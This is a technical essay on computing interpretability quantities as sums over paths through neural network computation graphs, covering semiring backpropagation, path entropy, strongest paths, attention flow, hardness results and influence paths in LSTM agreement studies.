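# Which interpretability quantities can be computed exactly by summing over paths through a network

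## Networks as graphs and the paths through them

A neural network is a mathematical function made of very many simple operations, mostly additions and multiplications, along with a few fixed nonlinear functions such as the exponential. Training sets the weights in these operations. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody specifies what the trained network does with an input, and interpretability research tries to find that out. Mechanistic interpretability, surveyed at length in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), studies a network's internal workings as well as its outputs.

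One way to study a network's workings is to draw it as a graph, with a point for each operation and an arrow wherever one operation feeds another. One part can influence another only along the paths of arrows between them, and many interpretability measures are sums over these paths. Even a small network has too many paths for a computer to list, but an algorithm can compute some of these sums exactly in about the time of one backward pass, the sweep through the network that computes gradients during training. Establishing whether such a sum helps us understand the network is a separate and harder problem.

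### A small example

A computation graph is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are the elementary operations of a function and whose edges carry values between them. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, illustrate it with the function

f(x, y) = eˣ + (x − y)y

which splits into a = eˣ, b = x − y, c = b · y and f = a + c. At x = 1 and y = 2, a forward pass (evaluating the nodes in order) gives a ≈ 2.718, b = −1, c = −2 and f ≈ 0.718.

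The gradient graph has the same nodes and edges, but each edge is labeled with the local derivative of its end node with respect to its start node, evaluated at the given input.

| Edge | Local derivative | Value at x = 1, y = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x → a | eˣ | 2.718 |
| x → b | 1 | 1 |
| y → b | −1 | −1 |
| b → c | y | 2 |
| y → c | b | −1 |
| a → f | 1 | 1 |
| c → f | 1 | 1 |

The input y appears twice in the formula, so two paths lead from it to the output. The path weight is the product of the labels along a path. The path y → b → c → f has weight (−1) · 2 · 1 = −2, and the path y → c → f has weight (−1) · 1 = −1. Their total, the path sum, is −3. This equals the derivative of f with respect to y computed by ordinary calculus, x − 2y, which is −3 here.

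The labels depend on the input. If x stays at 1 but y changes to 0, the same two paths have weights 0 and 1. A gradient graph therefore describes the network at only one input, and a path that contributes most of the derivative for one sentence may contribute none for another.

### Bauer's formula

The agreement with calculus is no accident. In 1974 Friedrich Bauer showed, in a paper on rounding error, that for any two nodes vᵢ and vₙ of a computation graph

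dvₙ/dvᵢ = Σ (over all paths p from vᵢ to vₙ) Π (over all edges vⱼ → vₖ in p) ∂vₖ/∂vⱼ

A derivative is the sum, over all paths, of the product of the local derivatives along each path. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) traces the graph representation to work by Kantorovich in 1957.

The proof applies the chain rule node by node. The derivative of a node v is a sum over the nodes w that feed directly into it, where each term is ∂v/∂w times the derivative of w. Suppose Bauer's formula already holds for every w. Multiplying the weight of each path into w by the last label, ∂v/∂w, then gives the weight of that path extended to v. Every path into v arrives from exactly one w, so summing these weights counts each path once and gives the formula for v. Working forward from the source proves the formula for every node.

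Eisner (2016) notes in passing, in *Inside-Outside and Forward-Backward Algorithms Are Just Backprop*, that when one quantity affects the result along several routes, the combined effect is additive as the change shrinks to zero. This is why the contributions of different routes can be added. For a change of nonzero size, the routes can interfere with one another, which causes much of the later trouble with path sums.

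The proof also suggests an efficient way to calculate, which is to store one derivative per node instead of listing the paths. The same method works for any pair of operations that form a semiring, the most familiar pair being addition and multiplication.

### How many paths there are

Consecutive layers in a network are fully connected if every node connects to every node in the next layer. A network like this with one input, one output and three layers between them, of d₁, d₂ and d₃ nodes, has d₁d₂d₃ paths from input to output, because a path passes through one node in each layer. *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024) gives this count. Each further layer multiplies the number of paths by its width. At a fixed width, the number of paths therefore grows exponentially with depth, while the number of edges grows linearly. For example, ten layers of 100 nodes give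 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, paths but only 90,200 edges.

Listing every path is feasible only in small networks. Du and colleagues describe an earlier method that ranked paths by enumerating them all. It handled the 40,000 paths of a two-layer LSTM, an older kind of language network, but a follow-up on the larger model BERT had to use an approximation that could miss the right paths.

Sampling paths can fail too. In *Randomized Automatic Differentiation*, Oktay, McGreivy and colleagues (2020) estimated derivatives from a random selection of paths to save memory in training. This works well when a graph consists of a few separate routes, but in densely connected layers the variance of the estimate grew exponentially with depth. Their first attempts on neural networks did not converge, so they had to tailor the sampling to particular parts of the network.

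The number of paths also depends on what counts as a node. If each node stands for a whole vector of values, the edge labels become matrices, and Bauer's formula becomes a sum of matrix products. One path in this coarser graph stands for many paths in the fine one, so the three-layer example above shrinks to a single path. Researchers who study language models usually work with coarse graphs like this, so by "a path" they tend to mean a route through large components rather than through single numbers.

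### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The layers then add to that vector one after another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each token position the residual stream:

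xᵢ after layer ℓ = embedding of token i + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer ℓ

At the end, a fixed matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score for each possible next token.

Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working side by side, and heads are the only components that move information from one token position to another. Each head computes a score for every pair of positions, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses these weights to mix vectors:

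- scores: sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) / √d
- softmax pattern: Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)
- values and output: hᵢ = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_V xⱼ)

Here the W's are learned matrices, d is the dimension of the vectors W_Q xᵢ and W_K xⱼ (the query and the key), and j and k run over the positions up to and including i. The vectors W_V xⱼ are the values. The input x therefore enters a head by two routes, supplying the values and helping to set the pattern that weights them.

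The other kind of layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which treats each position separately:

m(x) = W_out φ(W_in x)

The activation function φ acts on each number separately. ReLU, the simplest common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero. GELU is similar but smooth.

Most transformers also rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it. Layer normalization does this by

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β

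where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of x, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Many newer models use the simpler RMSNorm, which neither subtracts a mean nor adds β:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √(mean of the squared entries of x)

In practice, both add a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. Elhage and colleagues point out that subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation and that the learned scale and shift can be merged into neighbouring weights. Only the division can't be absorbed into a fixed matrix, because the divisor depends on the input.

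Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so a path can skip any layer. In a model of 12 blocks, each with one attention layer of 12 heads and one MLP layer, a path can cross each attention layer in 13 ways (through one of the heads or past them all) and each MLP layer in two. That makes 26 ways to cross each block and 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, paths through the whole model, not counting the different token positions a path can visit.

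### What a circuit explanation is

Nobody can read 10¹⁷ paths, but circuit researchers hope that very few of them matter for any one behaviour. Barez and colleagues trace this research to 2020 work by Olah and colleagues, which treated networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms.

A circuit is a small subgraph of the component-level graph, such as some heads and MLP layers and some of the edges between them. A circuit explanation is the claim that this subgraph carries out a given task, with an account of how. The usual test, as stated in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), is to ablate everything outside the circuit, for example by setting it to zero or to its average value, and check whether the model still behaves as before on a set of examples. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*,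 instead give each edge outside the circuit the value it would have had on a deliberately altered prompt.

Both tests are interventions on the model. A path weight is a product of derivatives, which is computed without any intervention. A large path sum can suggest where to look for a circuit, but it does not show that the circuit is there. The standard workflow also averages scores over all the examples of a task and returns one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* argues that this procedure cannot reveal whether the model handles different examples by different mechanisms.

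### Freezing

Path analysis is simplest in a linear network, where edge labels do not depend on the input. Transformers are not linear, but researchers can often make a large part of one linear by freezing, which means holding an input-dependent factor at the value it took on one input. Elhage and colleagues explain freezing attention patterns as running the model twice. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second uses the recorded patterns regardless of the new attention scores. In an attention-only transformer, the logits are then a linear function of the tokens, ignoring normalization.

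In the toy function, both factors of the product c = b · y depend on y. Freezing the second factor at 2 changes the function to eˣ + 2(x − y). This removes the edge y → c and, with it, the path of weight −1. Only the path of weight −2 remains, so the derivative with respect to y is −2 instead of the original −3.

Freezing an attention pattern cuts the graph in the same way, removing influence through the scores but keeping influence through the values. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) freeze both the attention patterns and the normalization denominators, and they replace the MLP layers with trained substitutes whose units are easier to interpret. They acknowledge that the resulting graphs show which information moved between positions but not why the model moved it.

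### Three meanings of "exact"

Papers on path methods use the word "exact" for claims that are easy to confuse.

A quantity is **exactly computed** if the algorithm returns the quantity as defined, with no error beyond rounding. The path sum of −3 is an example. Finite differences, which estimate the slope by nudging the input, give −3.1 when y is raised from 2 to 2.1. *Structural Optimal Jacobian Accumulation and Minimum Edge Count are NP-Complete* (Bentert, Crane and colleagues, 2025) also notes that finite differences have both truncation and rounding error, while differentiation on the graph has only rounding error. Exactness in this sense describes only the algorithm, so an exactly computed quantity can still be the wrong one to look at.

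**Exact reconstruction** means that the path terms add up to the model's actual output on the given input. The frozen toy function meets this condition because its terms, which are e from the exponential (kept whole as its own term), 2 from x and −4 from y, add up to 0.718, the true value of f. Multiplying each input by its full derivative, a common way to divide an output among the inputs, gives a total of 1 · 4.718 + 2 · (−3) = −1.282, which doesn't match the output even though both derivatives are exact.

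The most demanding sense is **exact prediction under change**, where the path terms give the true change in output when an input or component changes. This always holds for a linear function such as 3x + 2y, but it fails for the toy function. When y rises from 2 to 3, f falls by 4, but the path sum predicts a fall of 3 and the frozen function predicts a fall of 2.

The gap between 3 and 4 comes from an interaction between the two factors of the product, b and y. Raising y by 1 changes b by −1 and y by +1. The first change alone lowers the output by 2 and the second alone lowers it by 1, but together they lower it by 4. Tan and colleagues derive the general version for transformers. When two edges feed the same component, the leading part of their interaction is Δm₁ᵀ Q Δm₂, where Δm₁ and Δm₂ are the changes arriving along the two edges and Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the task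 score with respect to the component's input. In the toy case this gives (−1) · 1 · (+1) = −1, exactly the missing amount. Path weights contain only first derivatives, so no path sum on the gradient graph can include this term.

A model can meet the second standard but not the third. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms to their substitute model so that all its activations and logits match those of the original. They warn that the two models may still use different mechanisms and may respond differently to perturbations. They compare this to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point and less accurate further away. The comparison is loose, because a first-order Taylor approximation has the right slope at its starting point and a frozen model need not. In the toy function, the frozen model's slope in y is already off by a third at that point. The perturbation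 experiments by Ameisen and colleagues mostly agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations.

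## Which quantities over paths dynamic programming can compute

Dynamic programming stores one partial result per node instead of listing the paths. Backpropagation, the usual algorithm for the backward pass, does this with ordinary addition and multiplication, and Du and colleagues used other semirings to compute other totals. The strongest path can be computed this way after a repair, and so can a measure of how widely the derivative spreads over the paths. The method does not cover other questions about paths, some of which are provably hard.

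A small graph can show the differences. Its paths run from a source s to an output t through two layers of two nodes each.

| Edge | Label | Edge | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s → a | 2 | s → b | −1 |
| a → c | 1 | a → d | 3 |
| b → c | 4 | b → d | −9 |
| c → t | 1 | d → t | 1 |

There are four paths from s to t:

- s → a → c → t has weight 2 · 1 · 1 = 2.
- s → a → d → t has weight 2 · 3 · 1 = 6.
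- s → b → c → t has weight −1 · 4 · 1 = −4.
- s → b → d → t has weight −1 · −9 · 1 = 9.

The path sum is 13. Without the signs, the total is 21.

### Semirings and the backward recursion

A semiring is a set with an "addition" ⊕ and a "multiplication" ⊗ that obey these rules:

- ⊕ is associative and commutative, and it has an identity element 0̄.
- ⊗ is associative, and it has an identity element 1̄.
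- ⊗ distributes over ⊕ from both sides, so x ⊗ (y ⊕ z) = (x ⊗ y) ⊕ (x ⊗ z), and the same holds with x on the right.
- Multiplying anything by 0̄ gives 0̄.

The rules don't require subtraction or division. For any semiring, the total over paths from s to t is

T(s, t) = ⊕ (over all paths p from s to t) ⊗ (over all edges e in p) w(e)

where w(e) is the label of edge e. The backward recursion computes it as follows.

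1. Run the forward pass and compute the label of every edge.
2. Set B(t) = 1̄, and set B(u) = 0̄ for every other node u.
3. Visit the nodes in the reverse of the order in which the forward pass evaluated them. At each node v, take every edge u → v that enters it and replace B(u) with B(u) ⊕ (w(u → v) ⊗ B(v)).
4. Return B(s).

With ordinary addition and multiplication, the example gives B(c) = B(d) = 1, B(a) = 1 + 3 = 4, B(b) = 4 − 9 = −5, and B(s) = 2 · 4 + (−1) · (−5) = 13.

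The proof that this works is by induction, starting from t. The claim is that when the algorithm reaches a node u, B(u) is the total over all paths from u to t. For t itself, the only path is the empty one, whose weight is 1̄. Now suppose that the claim holds for every node v that u feeds into. Step 3 has then built up

B(u) = ⊕ᵥ w(u → v) ⊗ B(v) = ⊕ᵥ w(u → v) ⊗ (⊕ over paths q from v to t of the weight of q)

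By distributivity, we can move the label w(u → v) inside the inner total, where it multiplies the weight of each path q. Each product is the weight of one path from u to t. Every such path has exactly one first edge, so the total includes each path exactly once, which completes the proof.

The algorithm performs one ⊗ and one ⊕ for each edge. In the network of ten 100-node layers described earlier, it covers 10²⁰ paths with 90,200 of each operation.

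The number of operations is not quite the running time. Mohri, in *Semiring Frameworks and Algorithms for Shortest-Distance Problems*, gives the cost on an acyclic graph as

O(|V| + (T⊕ + T⊗)|E|)

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of nodes and edges, and T⊕ and T⊗ are the times for one operation. These times can be large. For example, sets of paths form a semiring in which ⊕ is union and ⊗ joins paths end to end. The recursion then returns a list of every path, and writing out that list takes exponential time, however few operations the algorithm performs. A quantity is cheap only if its partial results stay small.

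### From parsing to gradients

The method came to interpretability from computational linguistics. In 1999, Goodman, in *Semiring Parsing*, applied it to grammars, which often allow several derivations of the same sentence. With logical OR and AND, a parsing program determines whether the grammar generates the sentence at all. With addition and multiplication, the same program returns the sentence's probability, and with maximum and multiplication it returns the probability of the best derivation. In one of Goodman's examples, a three-word sentence has two derivations of probability 0.1024 each, so the sentence has probability 0.2048. (Derivations are trees, which matter for networks that multiply activations together.)

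Mohri's 2002 paper covered graphs in general. With minimum as ⊕ and addition as ⊗, the algorithm finds shortest paths, and Dijkstra's method is a special case. A graph with cycles can have infinitely many paths, so the semiring must meet an extra condition, which the real numbers with ordinary addition and multiplication don't meet. Mohri proved that the algorithm works with any semiring on acyclic graphs, which include computation graphs.

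*Expectation Semirings* (Eisner, 2001) defined a semiring whose elements are pairs of numbers, to compute averages over random paths through a finite-state machine. Later work usually cites the version in *Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Finite-State Transducers* (Eisner, 2002). *First- and Second-Order Expectation Semirings* (Li and Eisner, 2009) extended the method from paths to trees and from averages to variances. Du and colleagues later used the local derivatives of a neural network as the labels and called the result semiring backpropagation.

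Several totals on the example graph differ only in the labels and the operations:

| Quantity | Label for an edge with derivative w | ⊕ and ⊗ | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Derivative | w | + and × | 13 |
| Absolute total | \|w\| | + and × | 21 |
| Number of paths | 1 | + and × | 4 |
| Whether any path has nonzero weight | whether w ≠ 0 | OR and AND | true |
| Largest absolute path weight | \|w\| | max and × | 9 |

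Dynamic programming computes all of these exactly, apart from rounding. In a deep network, the products can become too large or too small for ordinary floating-point numbers, so Li and Eisner store each number as a sign and the logarithm of its absolute value.

Du and colleagues also use ⊕ to combine totals over several starting nodes, because a token's embedding has one node per dimension. This is equivalent to adding a new source with an edge labeled 1̄ to each of those nodes.

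Linear time can still be slow in practice. Standard neural network software supports only the ordinary derivative, so Du and colleagues wrote their own library, which took up to several minutes for one sentence on a six-layer BERT model. Maene and De Raedt (2025), in *The Gradient of Algebraic Model Counting*, show how much the implementation matters by running semiring backpropagation on graphs that represent logical formulas. For the ordinary derivative, their optimized program averaged 7.8 milliseconds, compared with 289 for a direct implementation of Du and colleagues' algorithm and 7,662 for PyTorch, a standard library. Maene and De Raedt attribute PyTorch's result to its poor handling of very large computation graphs, so the comparison may not carry over to neural networks, which consist mostly of large matrix multiplications.

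### Path entropy

A derivative of 13 could come from a single path or from millions. Path entropy measures this spread. Write g(p) for the weight of path p and Z for the absolute total Σ|g(p)|. Each path then has a share |g(p)|/Z, and the shares add up to one. Du and colleagues define path entropy as

H = −Σ (|g(p)|/Z) log(|g(p)|/Z)

It is zero when one path has all the weight and largest when all paths have equal absolute weight. The formula contains a logarithm of each path's share, which the recursion cannot compute directly because Z is unknown until the end. Splitting the logarithm solves this:

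H = −Σ (|g(p)|/Z)(log|g(p)| − log Z) = log Z − (1/Z) Σ |g(p)| log|g(p)|

The last step uses the fact that the shares add up to one. Two totals remain, Z and R = Σ|g(p)| log|g(p)|. The expectation semiring computes both at once, using pairs of numbers with the operations

- (p₁, r₁) ⊕ (p₂, r₂) = (p₁ + p₂, r₁ + r₂)
- (p₁, r₁) ⊗ (p₂, r₂) = (p₁p₂, p₁r₂ + p₂r₁)

and the identities (0, 0) and (1, 0). Each edge gets the label (|w|, |w| log|w|). Multiplying the labels of two consecutive edges gives

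(|w₁w₂|, |w₁w₂|(log|w₁| + log|w₂|)) = (|w₁w₂|, |w₁w₂| log|w₁w₂|)

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the pair keeps the same form as edges are added to the path. At the end of a path, the pair is (|g|, |g| log|g|), and adding these pairs over all paths gives (Z, R). An edge whose derivative is zero gets the label (0, 0), so paths through it add nothing to either sum.

In the example, with natural logarithms, the recursion gives

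- B(c) = B(d) = (1, 0)
- B(a) = (1, 0) ⊕ (3, 3.296) = (4, 3.296)
- B(b) = (4, 5.545) ⊕ (9, 19.775) = (13, 25.320)
- B(s) = (8, 12.137) ⊕ (13, 25.320) = (21, 37.457)

Therefore H = log 21 − 37.457/21 ≈ 3.045 − 1.784 = 1.26 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The exponential of this, about 3.5, is the effective number of paths, which is the number of equally strong paths that would have the same entropy. For comparison, four equally strong paths would have an entropy of log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. The text and the displayed formula in the paper by Du and colleagues give different signs for the second component, so implementations should use the signs from Li and Eisner.

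The second component works for any quantity that adds up along a path. If each edge has a value r(e), labeling the edge (|w|, |w| r(e)) lets us compute the weighted average of the path totals of r. Li and Eisner's second-order semiring uses four numbers instead of two and also gives variances and covariances. They also point out that the pairs are dual numbers, an old device for differentiation, since the formula for ⊗ has the same form as the product rule.

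Path entropy can change with how the graph is drawn, even when the derivative stays the same. Suppose we remove nodes a and b from the example and connect s directly to c and d. To preserve the derivatives, the new edges need the labels 2 · 1 + (−1) · 4 = −2 and 2 · 3 + (−1) · (−9) = 15. The path sum is still 13, but only two paths remain, the absolute total falls from 21 to 17, and the strongest path has weight 15 instead of 9. The entropy drops from 1.26 to 0.36 nats, or about 1.4 effective paths. An entropy value is therefore meaningless unless we specify what the nodes are, and comparing two architectures by path entropy is risky for the same reason.

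Grouping the fine-grained paths into routes through large components, such as attention heads, would avoid this, but the entropy over those routes is harder to compute. The absolute weight of a route is a sum over many paths, and the logarithm of a sum doesn't split into a term for each edge. Li and Eisner face the same obstacle with translations that have several derivations each, and they note that the entropy over the translated strings is intractable. The entropy over derivations, which corresponds to the entropy over single paths, remains easy to compute.

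### Maximum and negative numbers

For the strongest path, Du and colleagues replace addition with maximum and call the result the max-product semiring. They define it on all real numbers, together with plus and minus infinity. It is not a semiring on that set, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the order of two values, so multiplication does not distribute over maximum:

- −1 · max(4, −9) = −4
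- max(−1 · 4, −1 · −9) = 9

The rule for 0̄ fails too. The identity for maximum is minus infinity, but multiplying it by −1 gives plus infinity.

On the example graph, the failure makes the recursion return 6, although the largest path weight is 9. The recursion gives B(a) = max(1, 3) = 3 and B(b) = max(4, −9) = 4, so B(s) = max(2 · 3, −1 · 4) = 6. At node b it keeps 4 and drops −9, but the edge from s to b has label −1, which would have turned −9 into 9. Linguists did not face this problem because probabilities are never negative. Goodman's version of the semiring contains only the numbers from 0 to 1.

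The program by Du and colleagues avoids the error. According to their appendix, it stores two values at each node, the most positive and the most negative path weight from there to the output. Each edge multiplies both values by its label and, if the label is negative, swaps them. In the example, node a stores (3, 1) and node b stores (4, −9). The edge from s to a contributes (6, 2), and the edge from s to b, with label −1, contributes (9, −4). Node s therefore stores (9, −4), the correct maximum and minimum. The program also records which edge produced each value so it can trace the winning path.

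The repair restores a true semiring. Each pair of extreme values defines an interval, ⊕ takes the smallest interval containing both inputs, and ⊗ multiplies intervals by the usual rules of interval arithmetic. The distributive law holds because the largest and smallest products of two intervals always occur at endpoints.

Taking absolute values of all labels also works, but it finds the path with the largest effect in either direction instead of the most positive path. If the edge s → b had the label +1, the path weights would be 2, 6, 4 and −9. The most positive path would have weight 6, while the strongest in absolute value would have weight −9.

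### Several paths, path lengths and shares

The strongest path in the example accounts for only 9/21, or 43%, of the absolute total, so the next strongest paths matter too. To find the k strongest paths, each node stores a sorted list of k values instead of one. ⊕ merges two lists and keeps the k best entries, while ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the other and keeps the k best products. Goodman and Mohri both describe semirings of this kind, though Mohri's adds distances instead of multiplying. With absolute values and k = 2, node a stores (3, 1), node b stores (9, 4), and s merges (6, 2) with (9, 4) to get (9, 6). The amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to k. For signed weights, each node must store the k most positive and the k most negative values. Du and colleagues left finding the k strongest paths to future work, but there is no mathematical obstacle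 to it.

Totals by path length are useful in transformers, where a path can pass through a layer or skip it. Polynomials make this possible. Multiply the label of every edge that should count by a variable z, and leave the other labels alone. The recursion then returns a polynomial in which the coefficient of zᵏ is the total weight of the paths with exactly k counted edges. For example, counting the two edges into d gives B(a) = 1 + 3z and B(b) = 4 − 9z, so

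B(s) = 2(1 + 3z) − (4 − 9z) = −2 + 15z

The paths that avoid d sum to −2, and those that pass through d sum to 15. In a transformer, counting the edges that enter a layer would separate the direct path from the paths through one layer, two layers and so on. A network with L layers needs polynomials of degree at most L, so the amount of computation grows by a factor of at most L + 1.

The share of the total that passes through one edge requires a forward recursion as well. Let F(u) be the total over paths from s to u, which the same algorithm computes in the opposite direction. Every path through the edge u → v consists of a path from s to u, the edge itself and a path from v to t. By distributivity, the total over all such paths is

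F(u) ⊗ w(u → v) ⊗ B(v)

In a 2016 tutorial on parsing, Eisner obtains the probability of a phrase in the same way, by multiplying an inner weight by an outer weight and dividing by Z. Two passes are enough for all edges at once. Four edges of the example show how much the signs matter:

| Edge | Signed total | Share of 13 | Absolute total | Share of 21 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s → a | 8 | 62% | 8 | 38% |
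| s → b | 5 | 38% | 13 | 62% |
| c → t | −2 | −15% | 6 | 29% |
| d → t | 15 | 115% | 15 | 71% |

More of the derivative passes through a than through b when path contributions keep their signs, but the order reverses when we use absolute values, because the two paths through b partly cancel in the signed sum. Signed shares can also be negative or exceed 100%, so it is misleading to call them the portion of the gradient that flows through a component. Absolute shares behave like probabilities, but they include contributions that cancel in the derivative.

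The absolute edge totals also make path entropy simpler to compute. Li and Eisner show that R equals the sum, over all edges, of the absolute total through the edge times log|w|. In the example, that is 8 log 2 + 6 log 3 + 4 log 4 + 9 log 9 ≈ 37.457, as before. Once the absolute labels are available, we can therefore compute the entropy with ordinary addition and multiplication.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

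Each of these quantities needs only a small summary at each node, which the algorithm can extend along an edge and merge with other summaries. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced two popular measures of attention that show what happens when no such summary exists. The nodes in their graph are token positions at each layer, and the edge labels are attention weights averaged over heads. They also mix in an edge from each position to itself, because the residual stream carries each token's vector past the attention layer.

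Attention rollout multiplies the label matrices of successive layers. The result is a path sum with ordinary addition and multiplication, so the recursion can compute it exactly. However, its labels are attention weights rather than derivatives, so it ignores the value vectors and the MLP layers.

Attention flow treats the same labels as capacities and computes the maximum flow from one node to another. Paths that share an edge must divide its capacity, so the maximum flow is not a sum over separate paths. With the absolute labels of the example as capacities, the two edges into t can carry only 1 each, so the maximum flow from s to t is 2. A recursion that stored the maximum flow from each node to t would record 2 at a and 2 at b. It would then limit these by the capacities 2 and 1 of the edges from s and return 2 + 1 = 3. This is too high because a and b both rely on the same two edges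 into t, which a single number at each node cannot express.

Attention flow can still be computed in polynomial time. Standard maximum-flow algorithms do this by repeatedly finding a route with spare capacity, rerouting earlier flow where necessary. A quantity can therefore be practical to compute even if it falls outside the semiring framework, although it usually takes more computation than a backward pass.

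### Counting strong paths

Counting the paths whose weight is above some threshold is hard in general, even though it seems like a small step from finding the strongest path.

The obvious proof that counting paths above a weight threshold is hard uses the knapsack problem, which concerns choosing items with given sizes to reach a target. It represents the items as a chain with one stage each. Each stage has two routes, one labeled 2 to the power of the item's size and the other labeled 1. Each path corresponds to a selection of items, and its weight is 2 to the power of their total size, so counting the paths above a threshold counts the selections above a target size. The proof is valid only if the labels are stored compactly, for example as logarithms. Written out in full, 2 to the power of a large size takes an enormous number of digits, and when the sizes are small, dynamic programming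 solves the knapsack problem quickly.

A fast method for counting paths with weight at or above a threshold would solve the exact cover problem, which is NP-complete, so no such method exists unless P = NP. In the exact cover problem, we are given a set of elements and a list of triples, and must decide whether some of the triples cover every element exactly once. To turn this into a path-counting problem, we assign a different prime to each element and give each triple a stage with two routes, one labeled with the product of the triple's three primes and the other with 1. A path's weight is the product of its labels, and the path selects the triples whose products it includes. With six elements and the primes 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, the triple of the first three elements gets 30 and the triple of the last three gets 1,001. Because every whole number has only one factorization into primes,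 the selected triples form an exact cover if and only if the path's weight equals the product of all the primes, here 30,030. The number of exact covers is therefore the number of paths with weight at least 30,030 minus the number with weight at least 30,031.

An approximate count is much easier. Rounding the logarithm of the absolute value of each edge label to a grid turns path weights into whole-number lengths, and polynomials can then be used to compute a histogram of those lengths. The rounding error for a path is at most half a grid step per edge. If only a few paths exceed the threshold, we can also count them by listing paths from strongest to weakest until the weights fall below it.

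### Paths that do not meet

The Lindström–Gessel–Viennot lemma gives a signed total weight over all systems of n paths that join n sources to n outputs and have no node in common. The weight of a system is the product of its path weights. The total equals the determinant of the matrix whose entries are the path sums from each source to each output. Each node-disjoint system counts with a plus or minus sign, depending on how it pairs sources with outputs. Systems in which paths meet cancel out, because two meeting paths can exchange their remaining parts, which reverses the sign without changing the weight.

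In the example, with sources a and b and outputs c and d, the matrix is

| | c | d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1 | 3 |
| b | 4 | −9 |

Its determinant is 1 · (−9) − 3 · 4 = −21. For larger matrices, Gaussian elimination computes the determinant in about n³ steps, even though the number of pairings grows faster than exponentially.

The total without the pairing signs is −9 + 12 = 3. When every source connects directly to every output, this total is the permanent of the matrix, which has the same terms as the determinant but adds them all. Without the cancellation that the pairing signs provide, the total is much harder to compute. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both proofs have versions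 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The theorem implies that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent over the ordinary numbers, so rearranging the sums and products cannot make the unsigned total as easy to compute as the signed one. The theorem does not cover algorithms that compare numbers or work on their digits. For those, the evidence of difficulty is Leslie Valiant's 1979 proof that the permanent is as hard as any counting problem in the class #P, which includes counting exact covers.

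### Many derivatives at once

One backward pass gives the derivative of a single output with respect to every node. A network with n inputs and m outputs has an mn-entry matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, which takes m backward passes or n forward passes to compute. Combining edges in a different order can require fewer multiplications, but Naumann (2008) showed in *Optimal Jacobian Accumulation is NP-Complete* that finding the order with the fewest is intractable in general. That proof relied on algebraic relations between the edge labels, and Bentert and colleagues later proved a similar result for independent labels. The Jacobian can still be computed in polynomial time, but this takes a lot of computation for a language model, which has an output for each of about 100,000 possible next tokens. Researchers usually choose one logit, or the difference between two, so that one backward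 pass is enough.

Second derivatives, which describe how two changes interact, take more work to compute than first derivatives because there is one for every pair of inputs. Together they form the Hessian matrix. Maene and De Raedt proved that the well-structured graphs used in logic do not, in general, allow a more compact form of the Hessian. For v variables, they construct a graph whose Hessian contains any chosen pattern of v² bits, so storing every such matrix in less space would require compressing arbitrary data without loss, which is impossible. They also prove that no graph of linear size computes the step of Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian. Their results concern logic circuits, but a neural network's Hessian also has one entry for every pair of inputs. Computing a single row takes only a constant factor more work than computing the gradient,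 and for logic circuits, one backward recursion with the pairs of the expectation semiring gives that row.

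## Strongest paths and the spread of paths in trained networks

Between 2015 and 2023, researchers applied path totals to image classifiers, graph networks and small language models. Most of the language experiments concerned subject-verb agreement, such as whether a model prefers "run" to "runs" after "the boys behind the tree". Linguists call "tree" an attractor because it comes between the subject and the verb, differs from the subject in number, and can lead a model to favor the wrong verb form.

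### Listing every path in an LSTM

In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) listed every path from the subject to the verb in a two-layer LSTM trained on Wikipedia. An LSTM reads one word at a time and carries a memory vector, the cell state, from each word to the next. Other vectors, called gates, control what enters and leaves the cell state. Each node on a path was one of these whole vectors, and the output was the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the incorrect one.

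Lu and colleagues averaged the derivative along a straight line from a number-neutral subject (the midpoint between the embeddings of "boy" and "boys") to the real subject, instead of taking it at a single input. They then multiplied this average by the difference between the real and neutral subjects' embeddings. The resulting path scores add up to the difference in output between the real sentence and the neutral one, apart from the error of averaging over a finite number of points.

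One path had the largest positive score in every type of sentence. It enters the first layer at the subject, moves straight up to the second layer, and stays in that layer's cell state until the verb. The table gives its share of all the positive scores.

| Words between subject and verb | Number of paths | Share, singular subject | Share, plural subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16 | 47% | 33% |
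| Prepositional phrase | 6,946 | 10% | 5% |
| Prepositional phrase and adverb | 41,561 | 7% | 3% |

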